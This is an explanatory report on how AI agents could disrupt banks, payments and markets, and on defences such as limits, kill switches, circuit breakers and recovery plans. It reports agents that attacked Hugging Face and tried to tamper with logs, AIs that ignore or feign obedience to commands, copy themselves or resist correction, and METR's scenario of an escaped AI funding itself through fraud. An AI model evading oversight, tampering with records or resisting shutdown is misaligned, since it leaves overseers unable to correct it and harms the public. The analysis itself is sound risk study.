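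Variety among agents would also help, as the table at the start of this section suggests, but it is easy to overestimate how much there will be. Even if dozens of companies offer assistants, most customers will probably keep the default settings. If one popular assistant moves savings by default whenever another bank pays a percentage point more, millions of accounts will share a threshold that their owners never chose. The split among DeepSeek's copies offers only partial protection, because a bank can fail after losing half its deposits.

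A bank can't easily measure this risk. Anand and colleagues suggest that financial institutions may need to know whether and how their customers use AI. But an agent that logs in with a customer's password looks like the customer. A bank that plans for depositors to react as slowly as usual may therefore not find out how many of them use agents to move their money until the withdrawals begin.

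## Could the damage be stopped and reversed?

A bank can still respond to a run it discovers only when withdrawals begin, and a broker can still respond after its software goes wrong. The scenario's fifth claim is that such responses would come too late to protect the wider economy. How plausible that is depends on a series of defences, from one that can block an action before it happens to one that may take months to repair the damage.

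### Limits and human approval

A limit works instantly because the software cannot exceed it. For example, a bank could block its fraud agent from freezing any account that pays more than 50 people a month. This would protect a payroll firm however confidently the agent classifies it as a criminal network, but it would not stop the agent from freezing the accounts of 50 households one by one.

A bank can also make an agent ask a person before it takes certain actions. In its final guidance of 15 October 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) tells firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for this, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) adds that oversight should depend on how important and risky the task is, and on how autonomous, complex and explainable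 the system is.

Many small mistakes can add up, so the bank would also need a trigger based on the running total, such as twice the usual number of freezes in an hour. The FSB's guidance warns that an agent's abilities can change when it gets new tools or instructions, so the triggers need regular review.

The FSB also dropped its June draft's advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees", because agents may interpret goals in unexpected ways. Unlike the agent in the earlier example, a new employee told to reduce fraud wouldn't freeze every new account.

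But Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in her June speech *Agents of change* that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action is unlikely to be realistic. In its June draft, the FSB called real-time human monitoring impractical as the use of agents grows, and suggested that some monitoring may need another AI.

A second AI is fast enough to monitor the first, but it may miss the same faults. If three independent monitors each miss 5% of faults, all three will miss about one fault in 8,000. But if they rely on one model and overlook the same faults, together they still miss 5%. Nagaraj and Lee find a lower limit on missed faults, similar to the one they find for shared failures.

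### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The next defence is an automatic check on orders just before they go to market. Knight Capital, which accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lacked this check when its trading software ran out of control in August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure. To prepare for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began on 1 August, Knight's staff installed new code in the router, the software that splits customers' orders and sends them to exchanges.

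The new code reused a setting that had once turned on a feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying over the new code, and nobody checked the work.

Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software without retesting Power Peg. When the market opened at 9:30, orders with the reused setting reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which kept trading long after it had filled them.

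Knight had received a warning. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". The emails were not designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

The router made about 1,500 trades a second. Senior staff soon saw a large position building up in one account but couldn't quickly tell where it came from. Their monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit and lagged when trading was heavy. Staff then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, so Power Peg started running on those as well.

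When Knight stopped the orders, it held about $3.5 billion of 80 stocks that it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion more than it owned of 74 others. Its loss averaged about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

The account where the position built up had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block orders. At the average pace that morning, the position would have passed it in about a second. An automatic block could therefore have prevented nearly all of the loss before anyone noticed the problem. Knight's staff had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so they tried to repair it while it was still trading.

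Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used test data in the live market by mistake. It fixed that system but didn't consider whether its other systems could send wrong orders. Fixing only the problem that had already occurred would be even worse with an AI agent, because its next mistake may be completely different.

### Order checks and kill switches

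Knight broke a rule that the SEC had adopted in 2010. Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers to have controls that block duplicate or erroneous orders and orders beyond preset financial limits. The chief executive must certify the controls every year. Knight's compliance staff had listed the firm's controls and confirmed that they worked, but hadn't considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

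Since 2018, EU rules have required firms that use algorithmic trading to limit the price, size and number of their orders. Their systems must produce alerts within five seconds of a problem. They must also have a kill switch that can immediately cancel all of their unfilled orders. Exchanges must have a similar power over their members' orders.

Order checks work in a fraction of a second and catch orders that are too large, badly priced or repeated. They are much less likely to catch a harmful series of ordinary-looking orders, such as when a program sells bonds to trigger forced sales by other funds. A kill switch can stop such a program, but only after somebody recognises the problem, and it cannot undo completed trades. If Knight had used a kill switch after five minutes, it would still have had about $740 million of unwanted positions.

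Neither set of rules covers account freezes. A bank can build a kill switch for its fraud agent, but because of the shutdown dilemma described earlier, it also needs another way to screen payments while the agent is off. The bank must also prevent the agent from accessing the switch. Tampering is a realistic concern, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to alter their logs. An exchange's switch is safer from tampering because it runs on the exchange's computers.

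A firm's kill switch stops only that firm's trading. In her June speech, Breeden asked whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that could limit or stop all trading "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown", but she didn't propose a design.

Such a switch would be hard to limit to the programs that use a faulty AI model. EU rules require trading firms to label orders that come from algorithms, so an exchange can identify and stop a particular firm's algorithm. But the label doesn't show which AI model the algorithm uses. The authorities might therefore have to halt everybody, including buyers who could steady the price. Even if they could identify every program that used the faulty model, stopping them all at once might make a crash worse, as the withdrawal of buyers did in the Flash Crash.

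### Can a halt cause a panic?

A circuit breaker, a rule that halts trading when prices move too far too fast, works even when no one knows whose software is at fault. American exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. A 20% fall closes the market for the day. Separate rules can pause trading in a single share for five minutes.

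Market-wide circuit breakers halt trading when the whole market falls suddenly, whatever the cause. They miss prices that are wrong but stable, and faults that affect only some shares. Knight's trading helped move 37 stocks by more than 10%, but that would have little effect on a broad index. Pausing trading in individual shares would be more useful against such a fault.

The main objection to halts is that they can cause the panic they are meant to prevent. If prices have fallen almost to the level at which the market closes early, an investor who needs to sell shares that day has a reason to sell immediately, which pushes prices closer to that level. Economists call this the magnet effect.

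The clearest example is from China, which in January 2016 introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall in its main share index and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The rule closed the market on its first day. Three days later the market closed within half an hour of opening, because prices fell the remaining two percentage points almost as soon as trading resumed. The authorities then suspended the rule. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, a 2024 paper by the economist Hui Chen and three co-authors, gives a theoretical explanation. In the paper's model, prices become more volatile near the threshold, and the market is more likely to reach it than it would be without such a rule.

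The American experience was better. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the 7% rule halted trading on four days. A working group of exchanges and other firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. This evidence is somewhat weak, because the exchanges were judging their own rule and nobody knows what would have happened without it. The market closed more than 7% down on three of the four days, so the halts didn't end the selling, but they didn't set off a rush to the next threshold either.

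Design probably explains much of the difference. China's second threshold was only two percentage points beyond the first and closed the market until the next day. The American one is six points beyond the first and stops trading for only another 15 minutes, so investors there have less reason to rush.

Halting trading in only some linked assets can also distort prices. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds. Many of the funds own baskets of shares, and traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying one and selling the other. The halts made this harder, and some funds traded far below the value of the shares they owned.

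AI agents could strengthen the magnet effect, because they can calculate exactly how close a threshold is and sell before people can react. But halts may be more useful against a faulty agent than against frightened people, because fifteen minutes may be long enough to switch off a program but is rarely long enough to change investors' minds about a pandemic.

Banks can also halt withdrawals. Diamond and Dybvig showed that this can prevent a run if the bank knows how many customers need their money. In the previous section's example of 100 customers, the bank could promise to stop early withdrawals after the first 20. The other 80 would then get £1,462 each for waiting, whatever anyone else did, so they would have no reason to run. But if 30 customers needed their money, ten would go without. In Thailand, people went to cash machines because accounts were being frozen and nobody knew whose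 would be next. A short halt with clear rules is therefore less likely to cause panic than one with no known end or limit.

### Undoing trades, payments and freezes

An exchange can cancel trades made at plainly wrong prices, usually on the same day, but this does not undo most of the damage. After Knight's failure, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only the six stocks, out of 154 involved, whose prices had moved by at least 30%.

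Exchanges are cautious about cancelling trades because it can hurt people who did nothing wrong. Suppose a trader bought 1,000 shares from Knight at $10 and sold them to someone else at $10.20. If the exchange cancels only her purchase, she owes 1,000 shares that she no longer has.

Settlement finality makes a later correction even harder, because the money or shares have to come back in a new transaction. In August 2020 the American bank Citi meant to pay about $8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but sent them nearly $900 million by mistake. Some returned the money, but others kept about $500 million, and in 2021 a court ruled that they could. An appeals court reversed the ruling in September 2022, more than two years after the payment. Recovery would have been harder if Citi hadn't known who had the money, or if the sum had been too small to justify a lawsuit.

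Mistaken payments to the public are smaller and far more numerous. On Christmas Day 2021 the British bank Santander sent about 75,000 duplicate payments totalling £130 million. These averaged about £1,700 each, so the bank could hardly sue every recipient, and it had to ask other banks to help recover the money. An AI agent that wrongly sent thousands of instant payments would create the same problem, and dishonest recipients could move the money within minutes.

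Banks can lift freezes much faster, and Thailand told its banks to release innocent customers' accounts within four hours. But a bank that lifts every freeze at once also releases the criminals' money. It could instead let everyone spend a small amount while staff sort out the cases. In the earlier example, banks froze 45,000 criminal accounts along with many more honest ones. Letting each account holder spend £200 would give criminals at most £9 million. Honest customers could still buy food, although the allowance wouldn't help a business that had to pay its staff.

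### Four outages and a two-hour target

If a whole system fails, its operator has to restore it. Under international standards published in 2012 by committees of central banks and securities regulators, financial market infrastructures should plan to have critical systems running again within two hours of a disruption. They should also be able to complete settlement by the end of the same day, even in extreme circumstances.

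Four recent outages all lasted longer than two hours.

| System | Date | What failed | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|---|
| TARGET2, the euro area's system for large payments | 23 October 2020 | Software in a network device | 10 hours |
| Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments | 24 February 2021 | A maintenance process that ran during business hours by mistake | 3 to 4 hours |
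| T2, the successor to TARGET2 | 27 February 2025 | A piece of hardware | Most of the working day |
| CME, an American futures exchange | 27–28 November 2025 | Cooling at a data centre | More than 10 hours |

The comparison is loose for CME, because the two-hour target applies to its clearing house and not to its trading platform.

The outages did limited damage. In 2020 the European Central Bank (ECB) extended the payment day so that banks could finish their business. In 2025 some people in countries including Greece and Austria received wages, pensions or benefits late. The CME outage stopped trading in futures on shares, government bonds, oil and currencies, but it began on the evening of Thanksgiving, when markets were quiet. It could have done much more harm on a day when prices were falling and investors needed futures to protect themselves.

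Both TARGET2 and CME had backup sites, but a backup helps only if it doesn't have the same fault and somebody decides to use it. In 2020, switching TARGET2 to the second site in the same region didn't work, so staff had to move it to another region. CME expected its cooling problem to be short and decided not to move trading to its backup site. In the 2025 euro outage, staff reportedly suspected a database problem before they found the faulty hardware. The time people took to understand the fault and decide what to do mattered more in these cases than the speed of the machines.

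These outages are not typical, since short ones attract less attention. Dagens PS's *Riksbanken varnar för AI-hot mot bankerna* (2026) reports that financial firms in the EU sent authorities nearly 5,500 reports of serious IT incidents between January 2025 and September 2026, about 260 a month. The reports cover all causes, not just AI. None of these incidents became a financial crisis, which is good evidence that the system can cope with ordinary failures.

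### When a system keeps running but makes mistakes

All four systems in the table stopped, and their operators could start again from records that were mostly sound. Recovery is harder if an AI keeps running but makes bad decisions, because the bank then has to separate those decisions from the good ones.

Suppose a bank handles 2 million payments a day, and on Monday morning its AI starts sending 1% of them to the wrong accounts. By the time the bank notices on Wednesday evening, it has made 6 million payments, of which 60,000 are wrong. Restoring Sunday night's records would also erase the records of 5.94 million correct payments. If the bank keeps its current records, it has to find the 60,000 mistakes. Neither choice returns the money that has already gone to the wrong people, and restoring the old records would make the bank's books disagree with everyone else's.

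A two-hour target means little here, because it isn't clear when the two hours begin. The 2016 international guidance on cyberattacks also warns operators against resuming early if that could make matters worse.

Such a recovery can take months rather than ten hours. In April 2018, the British bank TSB moved about 5 million customers to a new computer system that had serious faults. Many customers couldn't use their accounts properly, and some could see other people's. According to British regulators, TSB didn't return to normal until December, eight months later. No AI was involved, and the failure barely affected the British economy.

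British supervisors are encouraging the largest banks to examine "bare metal" recovery plans, according to unnamed sources cited by the Khaleej Times. Under these plans, a system entirely separate from the bank's main technology can take over if the main one is compromised. Such systems are expensive and need clean copies of critical data, stored separately. The more often a bank makes copies, the less data it loses, but recent copies are more likely to contain the AI's mistakes, so the bank needs older ones as well.

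Bare metal recovery is better suited to a cyberattack than to an AI that makes poor decisions. If the bank rebuilds its systems and reinstalls the same model, the model will make the same mistakes, so the bank also needs an older model or a set of fixed rules that it knows to be safe. The FSB draft warned that returning to an earlier version can be difficult or impossible for some AI systems. If the bank rents its model, the supplier may no longer offer the old version.

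Breeden suggested another option, in which one institution takes over another's basic functions during a disruption. Her example was Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme, which began in 2022 during the war. This would work well if an AI failed at one bank, but if several banks used the same faulty model, there might be no healthy bank to take over.

### Emergency loans

A bank may run short of cash while it repairs its systems. A central bank can lend it money within hours if the bank has already arranged the loan and the assets that secure it. The loan can stop a chain of missed payments, as in the example of A, B and C.

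A central bank loan doesn't cover permanent losses, correct a false price or help a bank identify honest customers. It goes to the bank, so a household with a frozen account gets no direct help. The central bank also needs to know what the borrowing bank owns, which is difficult if that bank's records are wrong.

The loan also has to reach the bank, and central banks normally send large sums through the same payment systems that failed in 2020, 2021 and 2025. A central bank willing to lend any amount could still be unable to deliver the money until its own system worked again.

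### What the authorities are doing

The FSB's final guidance contains 12 recommended practices. PYMNTS reports that four concern firm-wide governance, including the board's responsibilities. The other eight cover the life of an AI system from its first risk assessment to its retirement, including choosing a model and managing its data.

These practices are not binding. When the draft came out in June, the law firm Orrick (2026) noted that the FSB did not intend it as an international standard. Orrick also noted that the FSB had not written it to address the risks of frontier models (the most advanced AI models), although some of the practices would help. The practices are also addressed mainly to individual firms, so ten banks could follow all 12 and still depend on the same model.

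Supervisors are asking more practical questions, according to the Khaleej Times. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators have asked banks what limits they place on agents, how they monitor and approve agents' actions, and how they can shut agents down. The regulators are still collecting information and have not told banks what to do. Euro area supervisors have asked banks to map where they and their suppliers use AI, and to make sure they can switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way. A source said significant gaps remained at some firms. The ECB also gave banks until the end of October 2026 to plan defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks, including better backups.

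Supervising banks alone may not be enough if the fault lies with a supplier. Reed and colleagues argue that regulation should cover more of the AI supply chain.

The EU has some of the necessary powers. Under its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, authorities can inspect technology companies they designate as critical to finance, fine those that refuse to cooperate with an inspection, and recommend changes. As a last resort, regulators can order banks to temporarily stop using a company that doesn't deal with the risks. That order would be hard to use against a supplier that many banks could not do without. The first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company that mainly develops AI models.

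Britain has had similar rules since January 2025, but they apply only to suppliers that the Treasury designates, and it had designated none by January 2026. That month, according to Computer Weekly, Parliament's Treasury Committee said that the authorities' "wait-and-see approach" to AI exposed the public to potentially serious harm, and its chair did not believe that the financial sector was prepared for a major AI incident.

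The Bank of England rejected that description. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that the Bank's tests will focus on whether herding could make sell-offs worse. In June, Breeden said the Bank was experimenting with simulations alongside Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. The simulations are meant to show which features of an agent's design lead to herding. They could also test remedies, such as trading halts or agents whose goals take account of the public interest.

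These simulations should help with market crashes, but they don't test whether a bank can manage without its AI. A more direct test would be to switch off the AI that screens payments at a large bank for a day, under supervision, and count how many payments still reach the right people on time. No regulator is publicly known to require this.

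## How bad could it get for the world economy?

If nobody can quickly correct a failure, the damage depends mainly on how many people lose the ability to pay, and for how long. Losing card payments for an hour in one country is a nuisance, but people would probably die if every large economy lost them for a year.

### Four levels of damage

| Level | Who is affected | How long it lasts | Nearest precedent |
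|---|---|---|---|
| Losses at one firm | One institution and its customers | Minutes to months | Knight Capital, 2012; TSB, 2018 |
| National payments crisis | Most people and firms in one country | Days to months | Ireland, 1970; India, 2016 |
| Global recession | Several of the largest economies | Months to years | The crisis of 2008 |
| Lasting collapse | Most large economies, including their central banks | Many years, with no recovery | None in modern times |

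The world economy produces roughly $120 trillion a year, or about $330 billion a day. A recession that cut output by 10% for four months would cost about $4 trillion. If a quarter of output disappeared for ten years, the loss would be about $300 trillion. Even the Great Depression was less severe than that. American output fell by about a quarter between 1929 and 1933, but was back at its 1929 level by 1936.

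"Catastrophic" is a fair word for a lasting collapse or a global recession as deep as the one after 2008, which put tens of millions of people out of work, but not for the failure of one firm, however much it loses. A national payments crisis could be catastrophic for people who can't buy food or medicine, but the world economy would probably absorb it, unless it happened in the United States or another country whose banks and currency other countries rely on.

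### Countries that lost part of their money

In early 1933, runs on American banks led most states to close their banks or limit withdrawals. On 6 March President Roosevelt closed every bank in the country. While the banks were closed, shops gave credit, and some towns and firms printed their own paper money. Congress passed an emergency law on 9 March, and from 13 March officials reopened the banks they judged sound. By 15 March banks with about 90% of the industry's resources were open again and customers were bringing their cash back, but some 4,000 banks never reopened.

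Industrial production rose by more than half between March and July. The reopening was one cause, and another was the dollar's fall in value after the government abandoned the gold standard in April. The episode shows that a country can survive the closure of all its banks if the closure is short and people trust the banks that reopen.

Ireland managed without its main banks for more than six months in 1970, when a strike closed them from 1 May until 17 November. According to Krueger (2018), in *Money and Credit*, these banks held about 60% of the country's deposits and needed until February 1971 to work through the backlog of cheques. People kept writing cheques that nobody could cash at a bank, and shops and pubs kept accepting them, often from customers they knew.

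Most cheques stayed with whoever first received them, but some passed from hand to hand like banknotes. Krueger shows that even a few of these could have mattered a great deal. If one cheque in ten was used for nine payments and the rest for one each, the circulating cheques would account for half of all cheque payments.

The Irish also had other help. About 90% of the manufacturers and builders in a central bank survey normally paid most wages in cash. The smaller banks stayed open, and 40% of the firms interviewed opened accounts elsewhere. British pounds, worth the same as Irish ones, also circulated more widely.

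Writers disagree about how much the closures cost. In the classic study, published in 1978, the economist Antoin Murphy compared retail sales with what he would have expected without a strike. *The cheque republic* (2016), a post on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog, reports that he found no evidence of harm to retail sales in 1970. Krueger reports that Murphy found significant losses in two months out of seven. Horgan, Kenny and Lennard, in *Banks and the Economy*, a paper revised in February 2026, say Murphy found that sales dropped significantly during the strikes. Krueger's version is the most specific, and it suggests a temporary dip rather than a slump. Retail sales also don't reflect all of the harm. Bank Underground quotes a builder with ten employees who said he would have been hiring 30 without the strike.

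Horgan and colleagues studied an earlier strike, which closed more than 99% of Ireland's commercial bank branches for three months in 1966. They dispute the popular story that Ireland "survived" without banks, because its economy had been thriving before the strike. Growth averaged 4% a year from 1961 to 1965 but fell to 0.8% in 1966. Electricity production dropped by 8.6% in the first month of the strike.

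The strike probably explains only part of that slowdown. Ireland lost more working days to strikes in 1966 than in any year since 1937, and bank staff accounted for less than half of those days. Output fell by only 0.7% in the second quarter and recovered in the third, although the banks were still closed for part of that quarter. The early months of the closure were worse than the later ones, which suggests people learned to cope.

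India provides the best measurement. On the evening of 8 November 2016, its government announced that the two highest-value banknotes would stop being legal tender at midnight. These notes made up 86% of the currency by value. Usable cash fell by 75% overnight and took months to recover because the presses couldn't replace the notes quickly.

New notes reached some Indian districts much faster than others, more or less at random. In *Cash and the Economy*, Chodorow-Reich, Gopinath and colleagues used these differences to separate the effect of the cash shortage from everything else happening in India. They measured activity with employment surveys and satellite images of lights at night, which also capture small businesses missing from official statistics. A district hit unusually hard had about 50 percentage points less of its currency replaced than a lightly hit one, but its output was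 only about 4 percentage points lower.

They estimate that the shortage cut national growth in that quarter by at least 2 percentage points. The true figure could be higher, because districts with plenty of new notes still lost sales when buyers in neighbouring districts had none, and comparing districts misses that loss. The effect faded over the next few months.

### What would be different today

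Indians lost their cash but could still use their bank accounts. Many switched to cards and electronic wallets, or persuaded shopkeepers to let them pay later. If AI systems blocked accounts or stopped transfers, people would have to switch to cash or cheques instead. In Britain, cash now accounts for only about a tenth of payments, and cash machines depend on the banks' systems. Few households have a chequebook, and many shops wouldn't know how to process a cheque.

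The Irish also knew that their banks would probably close, so they withdrew extra cash. An AI failure would come without warning, as India's announcement did.

Shopkeepers might also trust customers less if an AI froze some accounts than if every bank closed. When every bank in a country closes, a shopkeeper has no reason to think worse of a customer who can't pay, because everyone is in the same position. If an AI freezes one account in ten, the shopkeeper may suspect that a customer whose account is frozen is a criminal, and refuse her credit when she most needs it.

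Some things have improved, though. Firms often give their business customers 30 days or more to pay, so a supermarket could go on receiving deliveries for a while even if it couldn't pay its suppliers. It could use its loyalty scheme records to let regular customers buy on account. Once the banks had sound systems again, computers could clear in days the kind of backlog that took Irish clerks about three months.

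None of this would work forever, and Krueger argues that Ireland could not have gone on much longer. A shop that accepts £1,000 of cheques a week holds £26,000 of them after six months, and it can't tell how many other shops hold cheques from the same customers. A man with £500 in the bank could have written a £500 cheque to each of ten shops. As such risks grew, shops would have given less credit and trade would have shrunk. Krueger also cites an argument that the Irish experience doesn't apply where people doubt that the banks are solvent.

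### A $3.5 trillion estimate

The insurance market Lloyd's (2023) and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies have estimated that a cyberattack on a major payments system that disrupts business around the world would cost $3.5 trillion over five years, including $1.1 trillion in the United States. The $3.5 trillion is a weighted average of three versions of the attack.

| Version | Loss over five years | Stated chance |
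|---|---|---|
| Major | $2.2 trillion | 3.32% |
| Severe | About $9 trillion (implied by the average) | 0.50% |
| Extreme | $16 trillion | 0.12% |

The mildest scenario gets 84% of the weighting because it is by far the most likely. Multiplying each scenario's loss by its probability gives an expected loss of about $140 billion.

It is unclear whether the chances Lloyd's gives cover five years or one. Lloyd's presents them as five-year chances, but it also calls the three versions 1-in-30-year, 1-in-200-year and 1-in-1,000-year events, which would make them roughly annual. If they are annual, the chance of an attack within five years would be about 18% instead of 4%, and the expected loss would be four to five times as high.

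Lloyd's also didn't say in its announcement how long payments would be down, or how far people would switch to other ways of paying. Experience in Ireland and India suggests that both matter a lot. Lloyd's writes more than a fifth of the world's cyber insurance, so it has a commercial interest in raising awareness of the risk. The estimate is useful as a rough order of magnitude, not as a forecast. It also covers a deliberate attack rather than an AI that people can't control.

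In a second scenario from the same partners, Lloyd's (2024) estimated that a future pandemic would cost $13.6 trillion over five years, with a range from $7.3 trillion (1.1% of world output over that period) to $41.7 trillion (6.4%). By the same measure, the payments attack would cost about 0.5% on average and about 2.5% in the extreme version.

The 2008 crisis was much more expensive. Andrew Haldane, then at the Bank of England, estimated in 2010 that world output in 2009 alone was about $4 trillion, or 6.5%, lower than it would have been without the crisis. He put the eventual cost at between $60 trillion and $200 trillion, because output often fails to return to its old path after a banking crisis. People could still pay for things throughout, but they lost jobs, homes and savings, and banks lent much less for years. So a payments failure would do its worst damage if it turned into a crisis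 of that kind.

### An old kind of crisis, only faster

Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada think AI will make financial crises quicker and more severe but won't change what causes them. In *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023), they trace every financial crisis to the same three weaknesses: institutions borrow too much, they try to save themselves when trouble starts, and the system is so opaque that they stop trusting one another.

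Danielsson's lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence* (August 2026) describe a bank as an institution that maximises profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 and cares only about survival on the last one. On that day it must either run, by selling assets and withdrawing money from others, or stay. As with depositors in a bank run, the right choice depends on what the others do. Each bank therefore tries to guess what the majority will do and do it first, and an AI can make that choice in seconds.

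The AI would also be making the choice with very little experience of crises. The typical rich country has a systemic crisis only one year in 43, so four decades of data may contain just one, and the next will probably look different. Danielsson uses the term "wrong-way risk" for the danger that people come to trust AI because it does well in normal times, and then depend on it in a crisis, when it has the least relevant data to draw on.

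Most cyberattacks are costly but contained, and the damage depends largely on when they happen. An attack that banks would absorb on a quiet day could be far worse on a day like 16 March 2020, when investors around the world were rushing to turn assets into cash. A missing payment would then look like a sign that the sender was bankrupt. Officials would already be busy with the crisis, and their emergency loans might not get through. A hostile state could wait for such a day, or create one by spreading a false report that a bank was failing.

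The same reasoning applies to an AI fault, except that nobody chooses when a fault happens. It would have to coincide with a crisis by chance or be triggered by one. The second possibility is more worrying, because a model is most likely to go wrong in conditions that were not in its training data.

There are good replies to this view. Danielsson accepts that an AI could decide to stay, and would then calm the market by holding on or buying. Having few past crises to learn from also matters less for language models, which can reason about situations they have never met, as DeepSeek's did in the investment-fund experiment. Danielsson says that treasury departments are already among the largest users of AI in banks, but using AI to forecast payments is very different from letting it decide whether to run. Neither he nor Uthemann has estimated how many more crises AI would cause, or how much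 deeper they would be.

### Are the existing tools enough?

Cecchetti and colleagues are more optimistic about the authorities in their December 2025 report for the European Systemic Risk Board's scientific committee. They argue that the dangers come from how companies and societies choose to use AI, not from the technology itself, and think existing tools are "likely sufficient" if regulators adjust them. For example, banks might need more capital and more cash, and trading halts might need to be broader and more frequent. Central banks might have to lend faster and to more kinds of institution, perhaps with the help of AI. They also suggest making AI suppliers bear part of the losses their products cause.

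The report also considers a future loss of human control, in which an AI might ignore commands or only pretend to obey them, and might change the goals people had given it. Those in charge could still believe they controlled it. The AI might then create links and shared risks between institutions in ways no human could see, and make it harder to develop a substitute. Cecchetti and colleagues consider complete reliance on AI separately. Even a well-behaved system could do lasting harm if people forgot how to do its work.

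Their view that existing tools are "likely sufficient" is based on developments up to autumn 2025, and they warn that later ones might require an entirely new approach. They also say that more cyberattacks, similar models and dependence on a few suppliers may call for fundamental changes beyond the current rules for banks. Those are three of the main risks in the report, which makes "likely sufficient" hard to justify.

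The strongest objection is that most of these tools only absorb losses or slow down markets. A bank with twice as much capital is less likely to go bankrupt, but it still can't pay anyone if its software blocks every payment. The committee also links loss of control to AI becoming self-aware, but people can lose control of an AI that isn't. OpenAI lost control of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, whether or not they were self-aware.

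The committee's tools would help with crashes, bank runs and forced sales, through which most of the damage would spread. The committee is probably right about the failures that banks are likely to face soon, but its report has much less on how to recover from a failure in which the AI resists.

### Money as a means to something else

Some writers on AI risk worry less about a financial collapse than about what an AI could do with money. In 2024, researchers at METR described how an AI that had escaped its developer might earn money, for instance through online fraud, and use it to rent computers and run more copies of itself. Such an AI would need banks and payment systems, so it would have good reason to keep them working.

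*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, describes a slower way to lose control of AI, in which no system has to escape. Companies and governments have to pay some attention to people's interests because they need workers, customers and taxpayers. If AI did most of the work and made most of the economic decisions, they would have less reason to do so. In finance, AI systems might gradually come to decide who gets loans and which companies receive investment, until people could no longer change the outcome.

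Neither scenario fits easily on the scale at the start of this section, because output could keep growing while people lost influence over what the economy produced and for whom. If these writers are right, economic statistics might look good for years even in the worst outcome.

Finance is also one of the harder places for an AI to operate unnoticed. Banks check customers' identities, record every payment and can freeze accounts. The tools that wrongly catch honest sellers might also catch an AI. However, an AI can hold a crypto wallet without passing a bank's checks, or pay a person to open an account for it. None of these controls would stop the slower route, in which every loan and investment is legal and the institutions involved are pleased with the results.

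These arguments explain why control over money might matter to an AI with its own goals, but they aren't evidence that current systems have such goals. They also give little support to the claim that a failure in banking would by itself lead to wider loss of control. An AI would still need to use money to gain power elsewhere, for example by buying computers or paying people to act for it.

### Why a lasting collapse is hard to reach

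A financial failure doesn't destroy farms, factories or skills. If people can agree on who owns what and find some way to pay, they can start producing again. Evidence of past transactions usually exists in more than one place. When one bank pays another, both keep a record, and the central bank may too. Employers know what they paid their staff. If one bank's books became unreliable, investigators could rebuild much of them from records held elsewhere.

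Governments can also change the law to gain time. In August 1914, as war broke out and financial markets stopped working, Britain kept its banks closed for several days and then let many debtors delay payments for up to three months. A government could do the same after an AI failure, so that a firm with a frozen account wouldn't go bankrupt for missing a payment. A central bank can create as much money as it needs to lend. As a last resort, a government could hand out cash or vouchers while engineers rebuilt the banks' systems.

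This is a strong case against permanent collapse, but a much weaker one against a long and painful crisis. Rebuilding records takes time. Postponing debts protects debtors but delays payment to creditors, some of whom will need the money for food. India took months to print enough banknotes, even with a working government and sound banks. If several countries had to rebuild at once, there could be a deep recession even if every record could eventually be recovered.

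### What the disagreement turns on

Most of these writers would probably agree that an AI failure could cause a bad week in one country. They disagree about longer and wider failures because they start from different premises.

Duration matters so much because substitutes work only for a while. Ireland coped for months, but in a modern economy with little cash, some people might be unable to buy food after only days. Nobody has tested this, so estimates of the damage from a month-long stoppage are little more than guesses.

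It is also uncertain how widely a failure would spread. The United States, the euro area, Britain, India and China run separate payment systems, and a fault in one wouldn't normally stop the others. A failure across most of them would need a shared cause, such as a fault in an AI model or at a cloud company they all relied on, or a financial crisis that spread through markets. There is more evidence that a failure could spread through markets, because the 2008 financial crisis did.

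The case against collapse depends on the authorities' own systems staying sound, which Danielsson doubts they would. Central banks generally can't build the most advanced models, so they will tend to use less capable ones or buy from the same few suppliers as the banks. If their model has the same blind spots as the banks' models, officials may mistake matching results for proof that nothing is wrong. Danielsson and Uthemann recommend that authorities also use models from other suppliers, trained on different data. That would cost far less than a crisis, but it would help only if staff took the second model's results seriously when they differed from the first's.

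People disagree most about whether the AI would resist correction. An ordinary fault doesn't change while engineers look for it, but an AI that hid its actions, altered records or copied itself to other computers could undo their work, and they couldn't be sure that a backup was clean. They would have to remove the AI before they could rebuild. In the Hugging Face incident, agents tried to tamper with logs, but no AI is publicly known to have kept control of a bank's systems despite its staff's efforts to regain it. A lasting collapse would require an AI to do this in many countries at once, for long enough to exhaust both the substitutes for bank payments and the authorities' ability to respond.
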